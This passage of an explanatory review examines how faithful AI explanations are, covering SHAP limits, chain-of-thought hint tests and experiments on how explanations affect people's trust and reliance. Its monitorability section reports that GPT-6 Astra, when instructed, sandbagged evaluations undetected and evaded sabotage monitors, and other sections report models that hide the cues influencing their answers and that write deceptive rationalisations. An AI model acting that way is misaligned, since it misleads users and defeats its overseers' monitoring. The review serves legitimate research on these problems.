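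φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)].

It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's contribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which people often cite as reasons to trust them.

Suppose two networks estimate the chance that the lender will approve an application, using only income. The figures are invented.

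| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval at an income of 39 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Chance of approval at an income of 40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chance of approval at an income of 41 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Average over past applicants | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Score for an income of 40 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Her income is the only feature, so completeness requires it to have a score of −0.20 for both networks. But a small pay rise would help her with network A and harm her with network B.

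The theorem extends this to models with many features. Take any two ways in which the output might respond when one feature changes slightly, such as rising or falling. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide which of the two a model does. Call the chance that she is right about a rising model the specificity, and the chance that she is right about a falling one the sensitivity, in each case for the model that suits her rule least. Then

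specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

She could do as well without looking at the scores. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always answering "rising" gives 1 and 0.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can take a range of values around the applicant's own, and the baseline includes some cases outside the small neighbourhood she is asking about. Second, the model could be any of a large class, including models that combine the behaviour in question near her case with different behaviour further away. Neural networks usually form such a class. The proof works by keeping a model unchanged near the applicant and adjusting it elsewhere until the score reaches the required value. If she knew the model was linear, the second assumption would fail and the scores would be a good guide.

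The theorem concerns the worst case, so the methods might still do better on networks trained on real data. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores had predicted the result. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

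SHAP correctly divides up the difference between the applicant and the average, but it is a mistake to read its scores as predictions. For example, researchers analysing a clinical trial took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on how well the treatment worked. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out.

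*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for much simpler functions with correlated features, and suggests scoring features in groups. A joint score for income and address would suit the loan rule better than separate scores, because the refusal depended on the combination.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores with the effects of adjusting 116 features inside a language model, one at a time. The features were of the kind that sparse autoencoders find. SHAP's ranking of the features by importance had a correlation of 0.26 with their actual effects in one version of the experiment and 0.28 in another. SHAP did not reliably predict whether turning a feature up would raise or lower the output. The correlations for direction were −0.05 and −0.16, neither clearly different from zero.

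### The hint test

A language model can explain its answer before giving it, in a chain of thought that may affect the answer, or afterwards, when someone asks for an explanation. Both kinds of explanation are in fluent sentences, which people are likely to find more convincing than a heat map.

The most common way to check a chain of thought is to plant a cause and see whether the text mentions it. The test has four steps:

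1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the answer in the cue.
4. Check whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

In these cases the model chose C because of the cue, so an explanation of that choice needs to mention the cue.

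In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of whether models' explanations match what they did, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They gave the models worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the position.

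Those models are now old, and newer "reasoning models" are specially trained to write long chains of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two of them with six kinds of cue. James Chua and Owain Evans compared a reasoning model with an ordinary one. In the largest recent test, *Lie to Me* (2026), Richard Young ran 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights on 498 questions, for 41,832 runs in all. The table shows how often the text mentioned a cue that had changed the answer.

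| Test | Model | Cue mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans (2025) | DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model | 7% |
| Chua and Evans (2025) | DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 59% |
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of 12 | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of 12 | 89.9% |

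Training in reasoning seems to help, and some models from late 2025 mention most cues. In Young's results, a model's family and training predicted how often it mentioned cues better than its size did. The rate also depended on the kind of cue, and the reasoning mentioned only 35.5% of the influential "consistency" cues, which make an answer look like the model's own earlier choice. Chen and colleagues found that models rewarded in training for using a hint learned to use it but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

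Small differences between these figures mean little, because the figures depend on what counts as a mention. When Young applied three ways of classifying the text to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For cues that appealed to someone's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. The gap between DeepSeek-R1's scores of 39% and 59% may therefore come from the tests rather than the model.

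### Reasoning that the user never sees

Many reasoning models write a long working text and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases from 12 models in which a cue had changed the answer. The cue appeared only in the working text in 55.4% of cases, only in the final answer in 0.5%, in both in about a third, and in neither in 11.8%.

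If the lender used such a model and sent applicants only the final answer, most of them would not learn about an influence recorded in the working text. Young found a similar gap and suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it. Another possibility is that the final answer omits the influence only because it is a summary. The applicant is equally uninformed in both cases, but the remedy may differ. An instruction to list every influence might fix a summary that is too short, but it might not work on a model that had learned to conceal what influenced it.

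A variant of the test plants a false reason in the model's working text. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers asked models questions with a natural answer, such as Einstein, and inserted a thought about avoiding him. Some inserted reasons were mild, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, while others were declarations of hatred for humans. The models didn't disclose the insertions, even though these affected their answers.

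Models' reasoning can also go wrong without planted cues, which are artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found models that reached correct answers to hard mathematics problems by steps that no competent person would accept. They then asked the models to judge the same reasoning in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised the bad reasoning in all 13 cases that people had confirmed, and the researchers concluded that the strongest models know when they are being illogical. But it also flagged 40 of the other 56 solutions. A model that flags most solutions will catch most of the bad ones, so catching all 13 is weaker evidence of awareness than it appears.

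### Adding 36 and 59

Planted cues reveal one cause of an answer, while circuit tracing tries to follow the computation itself. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, who had traced how a model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin, used the same approach to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used several routes at once, which together gave 95. One estimated the size of the answer by combining a value near 36 with one near 60. Another used memorised patterns to get the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5.

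When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, write 5, carry 1, and add the tens. This explanation justifies the answer, but it isn't how the model got it.

The model had presumably learned to describe addition from people's descriptions of it, and learned to add by a different process during training. Nisbett and Wilson thought people did something similar when they explained their choice of detergent. But this case shows only that a model's explanation can differ from its computation. The model explained its answer afterwards, so the case doesn't show that a chain of thought the model actually used would be equally wrong.

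### Two arguments against calling it explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that people shouldn't treat a chain of thought as an explanation of a model without further checks. They say that in a faithful one, each step must follow properly from the previous ones, the conclusion must depend on the steps, and the text must disclose all the relevant causes. They don't require it to describe every internal operation.

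They give examples of models that break each rule. In the hint tests, the text left out a relevant cause. Other models made a mistake in their working but still gave the correct answer. For example, a model might calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct length, 13, in the next step without mentioning the correction, so some other computation must have supplied the 13. A model may also give the same answer after researchers delete a step, which suggests that it didn't need that step.

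Barez and colleagues think these mismatches arise mainly because transformers, the networks behind most language models, process information along many routes at once, while text has to describe steps one at a time. Several routes may lead to the same answer, so any single explanation is likely to omit some of them. Barez and colleagues describe the evidence for this as still emerging and based mostly on smaller models.

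They also estimated how often researchers make the mistake. Of 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought, 244 presented it as a way to interpret a model. The share was higher in papers on medicine (16 of 42) and on autonomous vehicles and similar systems (17 of 27). A doctor who reads a model's textbook reasoning about a scan may be unable to tell that the model relied on something else.

The computer scientist Advait Sarkar had gone further in 2024, arguing that the "explanations" language models write on request aren't explanations, because they don't reflect the process that produced the output. He proposed calling them "exoplanations" because they come from outside that process. He thought they may still be valuable, because they can prompt people to think critically about an answer. A pupil could use the school method for 36 + 59, for example, to check the sum.

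Sarkar's term fits a model's after-the-fact explanations better than a chain of thought, which can be part of how the model reaches its answer. It also rules out in advance the possibility that a model's description of itself is sometimes accurate, which researchers can test.

### Evidence in favour of the reasoning text

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) accept the results of the hint test but dispute what those results mean. They think a text that omits a cue may be incomplete without being unfaithful, like the loan letter that mentions only income.

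They first ran the hint test on three small models. By its standard, at least 80% of the chains of thought were unfaithful. They then applied two other tests to the chains that had failed. One replaces the whole chain with three dots and counts it as faithful if the answer changes. The other trains the model to forget a single step and checks whether the answer changes. These tests often disagreed with the hint test. In some settings, more than half of the chains that had failed the hint test passed one of the other two.

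Next, they generated many responses to each question. If a model leaves out the cue only because it has to be selective, some of its other attempts should include it. Suppose that n responses switch to the answer in the cue and c of these mention it. The chance that at least one of k randomly chosen responses mentions the cue is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. When the cue was a professor's opinion, one model reached almost 0.9 with 16 attempts, though the other two stayed below 0.5. When the cue was hidden in the question's formatting or consisted of black squares next to an answer, extra attempts made little difference.

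The 0.9 figure offers limited reassurance, because a model that mentioned the cue in only 13% of its responses to every question would reach about 0.9 after 16 attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). An engineer can read all 16 responses, but the applicant gets one letter. By Zaman and Srivastava's own reasoning, the results for formatting and black squares look like real unfaithfulness, because more attempts didn't lead to mentions of the cue.

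They also used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Some of a cue's influence on the answer passed through the chain of thought even when the text never mentioned the cue. This is good evidence that the text affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the text discloses what influenced it. Suppose a model sees the applicant's postcode, writes that her finances look unstable, and refuses her because of what it has written. Deleting that sentence might reverse the refusal, yet nobody could learn from the sentence that the postcode mattered.

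A model's written reasoning is more revealing when the model can't do the task without it. A model can follow a professor's recommendation to choose option C without writing anything down, but it may need to write out a long calculation. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) found that shortcuts that required computation showed up in the reasoning, while simple ones were hard to detect. The hint test mostly uses simple cues, so it may underestimate how much people can learn from a model's reasoning about hard problems. Loan decisions are probably closer to the simple cases, because a model can use a postcode without writing out any steps.

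Models can also learn to describe themselves more accurately. In 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to make choices about flats, loans and holidays according to randomly generated preferences, such as how much natural light matters compared with quiet. The models never saw these preferences stated, but the researchers knew them and could check the models' reports against them. When asked how much weight they gave each feature, the models answered with some accuracy. Further training made their reports more accurate, including for decisions that training hadn't covered.

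Belinda Li and colleagues, also in 2025, trained models to describe their internal features, the effects of changing their internal states, and the influence of particular words in the input. A model generally learned to explain itself better than another model learned to explain it, even when the other was more capable. Unlike Nisbett and Wilson's participants, the models apparently had some access to their own workings that an observer lacks.

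Both results are encouraging, but each has a limit. Plunkett's models followed simple weighted preferences, which are easier to report than a network's more complex tendencies. Li's team judged the descriptions by the results of existing interpretability methods, so a model could also learn those methods' mistakes. It isn't yet clear which of its internal representations a model can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues took up this question in July 2026.

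### OpenAI's finding about GPT-6 Astra

An incomplete chain of thought can still help someone watch for bad behaviour. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how well a person or program can detect what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. If a model writes down a plan to cheat on a test but not why it chose that plan, its reasoning is monitorable even though it isn't a full explanation.

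OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that monitorability fell from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical documentation as describing a "substantial decrease".

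OpenAI notes that the results come largely from tests that instructed the model to hide, and that in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the problem may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the finding that models reveal less when they don't need to write anything down. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning.

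Astra also uses "looped" transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly so the model can do more computation before it writes a word. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about competitors who might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

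The hint tests of early 2026 used models with public weights, all less capable than Astra. Faithfulness seemed to improve from DeepSeek-V3 to the best models in Young's study, but Astra shows that a newer model can be harder to monitor. Anyone who relies on a model's reasoning therefore needs to repeat the tests when the model changes.

### Testing against a known answer

Most tests of faithfulness are indirect, because researchers who already knew what produced an output would seldom need an explanation of it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that these tests aren't equivalent. One removes the features with the highest scores and measures how far the output falls. Another checks for completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the right total. SHAP passes this second test automatically because it is complete by design.

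Removing part of an input also makes it unusual. A network may respond strangely to a photograph with grey patches because it never saw one in training. The same problem arises when researchers delete or rewrite part of a chain of thought. If the answer changes, the original text may have mattered, or the model may have reacted to the unusual wording.

The hint test avoids some of this because the researchers planted the hint and so know one cause of the answer. But it counts only cases in which the hint influenced the answer. A model that mentioned every hint it saw, whether or not the hint had any influence, would get a perfect score, even though readers couldn't tell from its explanations which hints had mattered.

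A better test would train a model to follow a complete rule chosen by the researchers, as Plunkett's team did and as researchers do when they give a model a hidden fault for auditors to find. Researchers could train three copies of a language model to decide on loans. One would refuse people on middle incomes because they live in postcode P, another would refuse them because of their bank branch, and the third would ignore both. The training data would include people who live in postcode P but bank elsewhere, so that the rules gave different results. The researchers would then give all three copies the same applications and ask them to explain their decisions.

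If the reasons were faithful, they would differ between the copies in the same way as the rules. If all three copies wrote "Your income was too low", the reason would not depend on the rule, just as some heat maps stay the same when a model's weights are randomized. Some files should also contain a striking detail that none of the copies uses, such as a recent divorce, so that the researchers could count how often the reasons wrongly mentioned it. A separate model should also try to guess each rule from the applications and decisions alone. If its guesses were as accurate as the copies' own accounts, those accounts would have added nothing to ordinary testing.

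Researchers could also look inside the models. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) searches a model's internal activity for signs that a hint is driving the answer, both before and after the model writes its reasoning, and compares the results with another model's judgement of the written reasoning alone. If the internal signs pointed to the postcode while the text discussed income, the researchers would know that the text was a rationalisation, and they could confirm it because they had planted the rule.

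Even a good result might not carry over to models that weren't trained for the test. A rule that researchers install in a few hours may be easier for a model to report than a habit it picked up from billions of pages of text. A lender could partly address this problem by testing the model it actually uses on real files, without planting any rules. It would change one fact at a time, record which changes reversed the decision, and check whether the model's stated reasons named those facts and no others.

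## What explanations do to the people who receive them

A lender could confirm that its system's reasons match its decisions and still not know whether those reasons help the people who read them. Researchers test this with experiments. Many measure trust, usually by asking people how much they trust a system. Others measure accuracy, the share of decisions people get right with the system's help. The most informative experiments measure appropriate reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

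### Reasons without content

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) tested whether people accept a reason that tells them nothing. Experimenters approached people at a photocopier and asked to go first. Some gave no reason, some said they were in a rush, and others said they had to make copies, which is true of everyone at a photocopier. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

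| Reason | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "Because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but no better than giving no reason for a large one. Langer and colleagues thought that people respond to the familiar pattern of a request followed by a reason, and pay attention to what the reason says only when agreeing would take some effort. The percentages are rough, since they come from 120 people in six groups.

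A post on a statistics blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), found that the study it discusses had 1,514 citations, including recent ones that showed no scepticism. The post also cites a partial replication. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) found that people at photocopiers were less willing to let someone go ahead of them when the reason was something that person could control, such as not wanting to wait, so they were evidently listening to what the person said.

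In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues had thirty people use a prototype that recommended food, with real explanations, empty ones or none. People reported about as much trust with the empty explanations as with the real ones. The study measured only trust, and with so few people it could have missed a moderate difference. The stakes in choosing a meal are also closer to those of a small favour than a large one. A loan applicant has more to lose by accepting an empty reason, so neither experiment is good evidence that an empty reason would satisfy her.

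### Following advice that may be wrong

In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat, and only some people could see how it worked. Those who saw the workings of the two-fact model understood it better, in the sense that they could predict its estimates more accurately, but they didn't follow those estimates any more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

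Gagan Bansal and colleagues, also in 2021, chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally accurate, so that each had a good chance of correcting the other. People judged whether reviews were positive or negative in one task and answered questions from a law school entrance test in another. The system's advice made people more accurate. Adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further, but it made them more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

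Whether this extra acceptance does harm depends on how good the system is. If there are only two possible answers, the share of decisions that people get right is

pr + (1 − p)(1 − w),

where p is the share of cases in which the advice is right, r is how often people follow right advice, and w is how often they follow wrong advice. The table uses invented figures.

| | Right advice followed (r) | Wrong advice followed (w) | Accuracy with a system that is right 80% of the time | Accuracy with a system that is right 60% of the time |
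|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 80% | 60% | 72% | 64% |
| Explanations | 90% | 80% | 76% | 62% |

Here the explanations make people worse at telling good advice from bad, because the gap between r and w shrinks from 20 points to 10. Their accuracy still improves with the better system. A researcher who measured only accuracy might conclude that the explanations had helped people judge the advice, although people would have been even more accurate if they had accepted all of it.

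A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone, and giving people explanations made no significant difference. These results cover only performance, and an average can hide explanations that help with some tasks and do harm in others.

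Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people check advice when checking is worth the effort. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with help from a system that sometimes gave the wrong exit. The researchers measured overreliance, or how often people followed wrong advice. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. Explanations made little difference when solving the maze was about as easy as checking the explanation.

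By this account, a loan officer would benefit from an explanation he can check quickly. If the system gives an income of 40 as a reason for refusal, he can compare that figure with the applicant's payslip. But no explanation will let him verify at his desk the system's prediction that she won't repay. He can check the facts behind the prediction, but he could still accept a bad prediction based on correct facts.

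A recent experiment with parole decisions shows why the choice of measure matters. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people used an AI system with and without explanations about fairness. They agreed with the system on 56.6% of decisions with the explanations and 58.9% without them. Chance could easily account for the difference, since a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from a fall of 6.6 percentage points to a rise of 2.1. Participants' confidence in their decisions hardly changed either. The researchers counted agreement regardless of whether the system was right, so even a large fall wouldn't have shown that people had got better at rejecting bad advice.

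In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on a language model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave its sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can check sources, and when they notice a contradiction, they know to look for a mistake. This fits what Vasconcelos and colleagues found with mazes.

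### Arguments for false claims

Language models can also write persuasive explanations for wrong answers. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 589 Americans. Participants rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), received a verdict from an AI system, and could then change their rating. Some participants saw only the verdicts, while others also saw explanations. GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the explanations by completing the words "This is true because" or "This is false because". The researchers deliberately included some that argued for the wrong answer.

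The researchers fixed the verdict before the model wrote a reason for it, so the explanations were rationalisations by design. The table shows how wrong verdicts changed people's ratings of news headlines.

| | False headline, verdict "true" | True headline, verdict "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Additional effect of the explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The verdict alone accounts for about 70% of the total effect in both columns, but the explanation still made a wrong verdict considerably more harmful. The researchers knew which headlines were true, so these figures show that people's beliefs became less accurate. A study of trust could only have shown that people became more willing to believe the system.

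Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that falsehoods may be more novel or emotional. A simpler reason may be that they measured how far people moved in either direction, and someone who already believes a true headline can't move much further towards the truth. They also hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the figures in the table.

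People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly less likely to be misled. But participants found explanations less convincing when the reasoning didn't support the conclusion, so they were paying some attention to the content. Checking the reasoning is little help when it is valid but a premise is false. If a lender says, "Your credit history is too short, and we don't lend to people with short histories," the refusal follows logically, and the applicant can't tell from the argument alone whether either claim is false.

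Some researchers have tried making people think before they accept an answer. Danry and colleagues describe an experiment on food choices in which people had only limited access to the system's recommendations and had to form their own view. They followed bad advice less often, but found the process more demanding. In another experiment, a system asked people questions about a claim instead of explaining it. The questions helped people recognise flawed statements more than explanations from an always-correct system did. Both methods suit someone who has a decision to make, but an applicant who has already been refused needs information about the refusal, which questions alone wouldn't supply.

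### Accepting a lost court case

In most of these experiments, people used an AI system to make a judgement. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin instead studied how people respond to AI-assisted decisions made about them. In their 2026 study, 859 UK adults imagined losing a court case decided with AI assistance, according to UCD Smurfit School's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. One group learned how the AI worked, another how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

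On seven-point scales, cognitive trust (confidence that the process was reliable) averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Affective trust, or emotional confidence, rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it reached its recommendation. If the scale runs from 1 to 7, even people with explanations leaned slightly towards appealing, since their averages were above the midpoint of 4.

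The researchers think that explanations increased trust by making the process seem fair. Feeling respected was the strongest factor, accounting for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. This supports the moral argument that giving reasons shows respect for the person affected. But people can feel respected by a polite letter that gives a false reason, so measuring how they felt about the process doesn't settle whether the court treated them with respect.

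Other experiments also found that explanations can make decisions seem fairer. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) found this effect in responses from 4,250 participants to three kinds of public decision. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia) found that people thought human judges fairer than AI ones, but that the gap narrowed when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret. The gap had more to do with beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than with doubts about whether people could have their say. A detailed explanation might therefore lead someone to trust a court more because it seems to have examined her case carefully, even if it hasn't.

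The fall in intentions to appeal could be a good sign or a bad one. People who understand why they lost may be able to accept it and avoid a hopeless appeal. But explanations may also pacify people whether or not the decision was right. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that explanations can create "an illusion of accountability" while nobody properly examines the true reasons. In one of their credit scoring examples, an explanation cites stable employment even though the model doesn't use it. An applicant who believed it might look for a steadier job when she should have appealed.

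The published averages fit both readings. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 1,000 people lose their cases and the court decided 200 of those cases wrongly.

| | Wrongly decided cases appealed (of 200) | Rightly decided cases appealed (of 800) | Total appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Explanation that helps people spot errors | 160 | 320 | 480 |
| Explanation that only reassures | 96 | 384 | 480 |

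Both explanations reduce appeals by a fifth, but the first brings 40 more mistakes before a higher court, while the second leaves 24 more uncorrected. A court that looked only at the number of appeals couldn't tell which kind of explanation it was giving, and either kind would save it the same amount of work.

When a group chooses a policy, somebody usually has to lose even if nothing has gone wrong, and helping the losers accept the result can be valuable in itself. By contrast, a court that has misread the evidence shouldn't want the loser to accept its decision. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) tested a system that showed people how much support a policy was likely to have, together with personal experiences that others had described to an AI interviewer. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, using the system increased trust, perceived legitimacy and understanding of other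 people's views, although every participant met decisions that went against their wishes.

Real litigants might also behave differently from people who imagine a case. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in the UK justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes there had affected the people whose own cases went through them.

A survey by the Dutch data protection authority suggests that many people don't complain about a decision even without an explanation to reassure them. According to PPC Land, 19% of respondents said an organisation had made a decision against them that it couldn't explain. Of these, 44% complained to the organisation and 39% didn't complain to anyone. Among those who didn't complain, 31% didn't know they could and 27% didn't know where or how. An explanation that told them where to appeal might lead more of them to complain.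 The survey used a volunteer panel and had a 15% response rate, so its percentages may not hold for the whole country.

### Telling help from persuasion

To separate the two readings, an experimenter has to know which decisions are wrong. She could give each participant a loan applicant's file and pay a bonus for appealing against mistaken refusals and accepting correct ones. In half the files, the lender would have made an error that the participant could discover, such as recording an income of 50 as 40. She would then randomly assign one of four letters:

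- a refusal with no reason
- a courteous refusal with an empty reason, such as "Your application did not meet our criteria"
- a true explanation that gives the facts and the rule the lender used
- a plausible but false explanation

The help that a letter provides is the amount by which it widens the gap between appeals against wrong decisions and appeals against right ones:

[A(wrong) − A(right)] with the letter − [A(wrong) − A(right)] with no reason,

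where A is the share of people who appeal. In the invented court figures, the explanation that helps people spot errors scores 0.40, because people appeal against 80% of wrong decisions and 40% of right ones. The explanation that only reassures scores zero, because people appeal against 48% of both.

The courteous but empty letter shows how much of any rise in trust comes from courtesy alone. If people trusted the lender as much after reading it as after reading the true explanation, their trust would not depend on what they had learned. The false letter would test whether people can detect a rationalisation when they have the file in front of them. If the false letter led fewer applicants to appeal wrong decisions, it would have harmed them, even if they felt respected.

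The experimenter should test understanding too. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, hold that an explanation succeeds if the recipient's resulting beliefs about a system continue to fit its behaviour in new cases. The experimenter could therefore ask participants to predict the lender's decisions on other applicants, such as a colleague with the same income who lives across the river. Jacovi and colleagues point out that someone has to decide how long to search for a case that contradicts the recipient's beliefs. The search should include cases that separate factors that usually go together, such as postcode and bank branch.

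The same design would work for people who use AI advice, with the experimenter recording whether they follow the advice instead of whether they appeal. The experimenter would measure whether an explanation widened the gap between how often people followed correct advice and how often they followed incorrect advice. Kim and colleagues came close to this by recording reliance on correct and incorrect answers separately.

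### What people say they want

People generally say they want explanations, but often want accuracy more. Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues reported in 2022 that, at every level of accuracy they tested, people valued being able to understand AI decisions. People cared about this most when the stakes were high or the system was allocating something scarce. But in those same situations, they prioritized accuracy when they had to choose between a more accurate system and one that was easier to understand.

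In 2019, two British citizens' juries considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions if this made the systems less accurate. The jurors favoured accuracy for medical uses, such as diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice. The difference may come from how far people share the decision-maker's aims.

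In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems with randomly varied features and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The table shows how much each change in a feature raised a system's chance of being chosen.

| Change | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|
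| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% of qualified applicants to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The applicant gets a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

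Job seekers valued a large improvement in accuracy more than twice as much as an explanation, and about as much as an explanation and a right to human review together. Wang and colleagues caution that these figures are averages and don't give the rate at which any individual would trade one feature for another. The options also specified only a "meaningful explanation", so each job seeker could imagine the kind she would like.

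Wang and colleagues also asked whether people want such procedures only to catch mistakes. If so, the procedures should have become more attractive as wrongful rejections became more common, but the value of human review and of explanations changed very little between error rates of 10% and 30%. This is consistent with people wanting respectful treatment for its own sake. It doesn't rule out that they only want to catch mistakes, because an explanation can't overturn a decision by itself, and people may doubt that a review would work at a company that makes many mistakes. Nussberger and colleagues' results differ somewhat, since their participants rated understanding as less important when a system was more accurate.

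Explanations also don't remove the wish for a human decision-maker. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, reports that in 2018, 56% of Americans found it unacceptable to use automated risk scores for people up for parole, and 42% found it acceptable. The review also describes a 2024 American study in which people preferred human judges to AI judges overall, though racial and ethnic minorities viewed AI judges more favourably than the majority did.

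What people like in an explanation may differ from what helps them understand. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 54 people explain what a car did in 14 traffic scenes and 382 others judge the explanations. The more an explanation seemed to be about the car's purpose, the higher people rated its quality and trustworthiness. They rated counterfactual explanations lower. Yet Gyevnar and colleagues cite earlier work with simpler systems in which counterfactual explanations satisfied people more than causal ones and better helped them predict what the system would do. The later study measured ratings, not predictions, so it doesn't show that explanations about purpose would have taught people more about the car.

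People can reasonably want to know a system's purpose. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue that people who want to contest a decision need to know what the system is for, how the organisation uses it and how it weighs its inputs. But knowing that the lender's system exists to limit losses from unpaid loans wouldn't tell the refused applicant that her address had counted against her.
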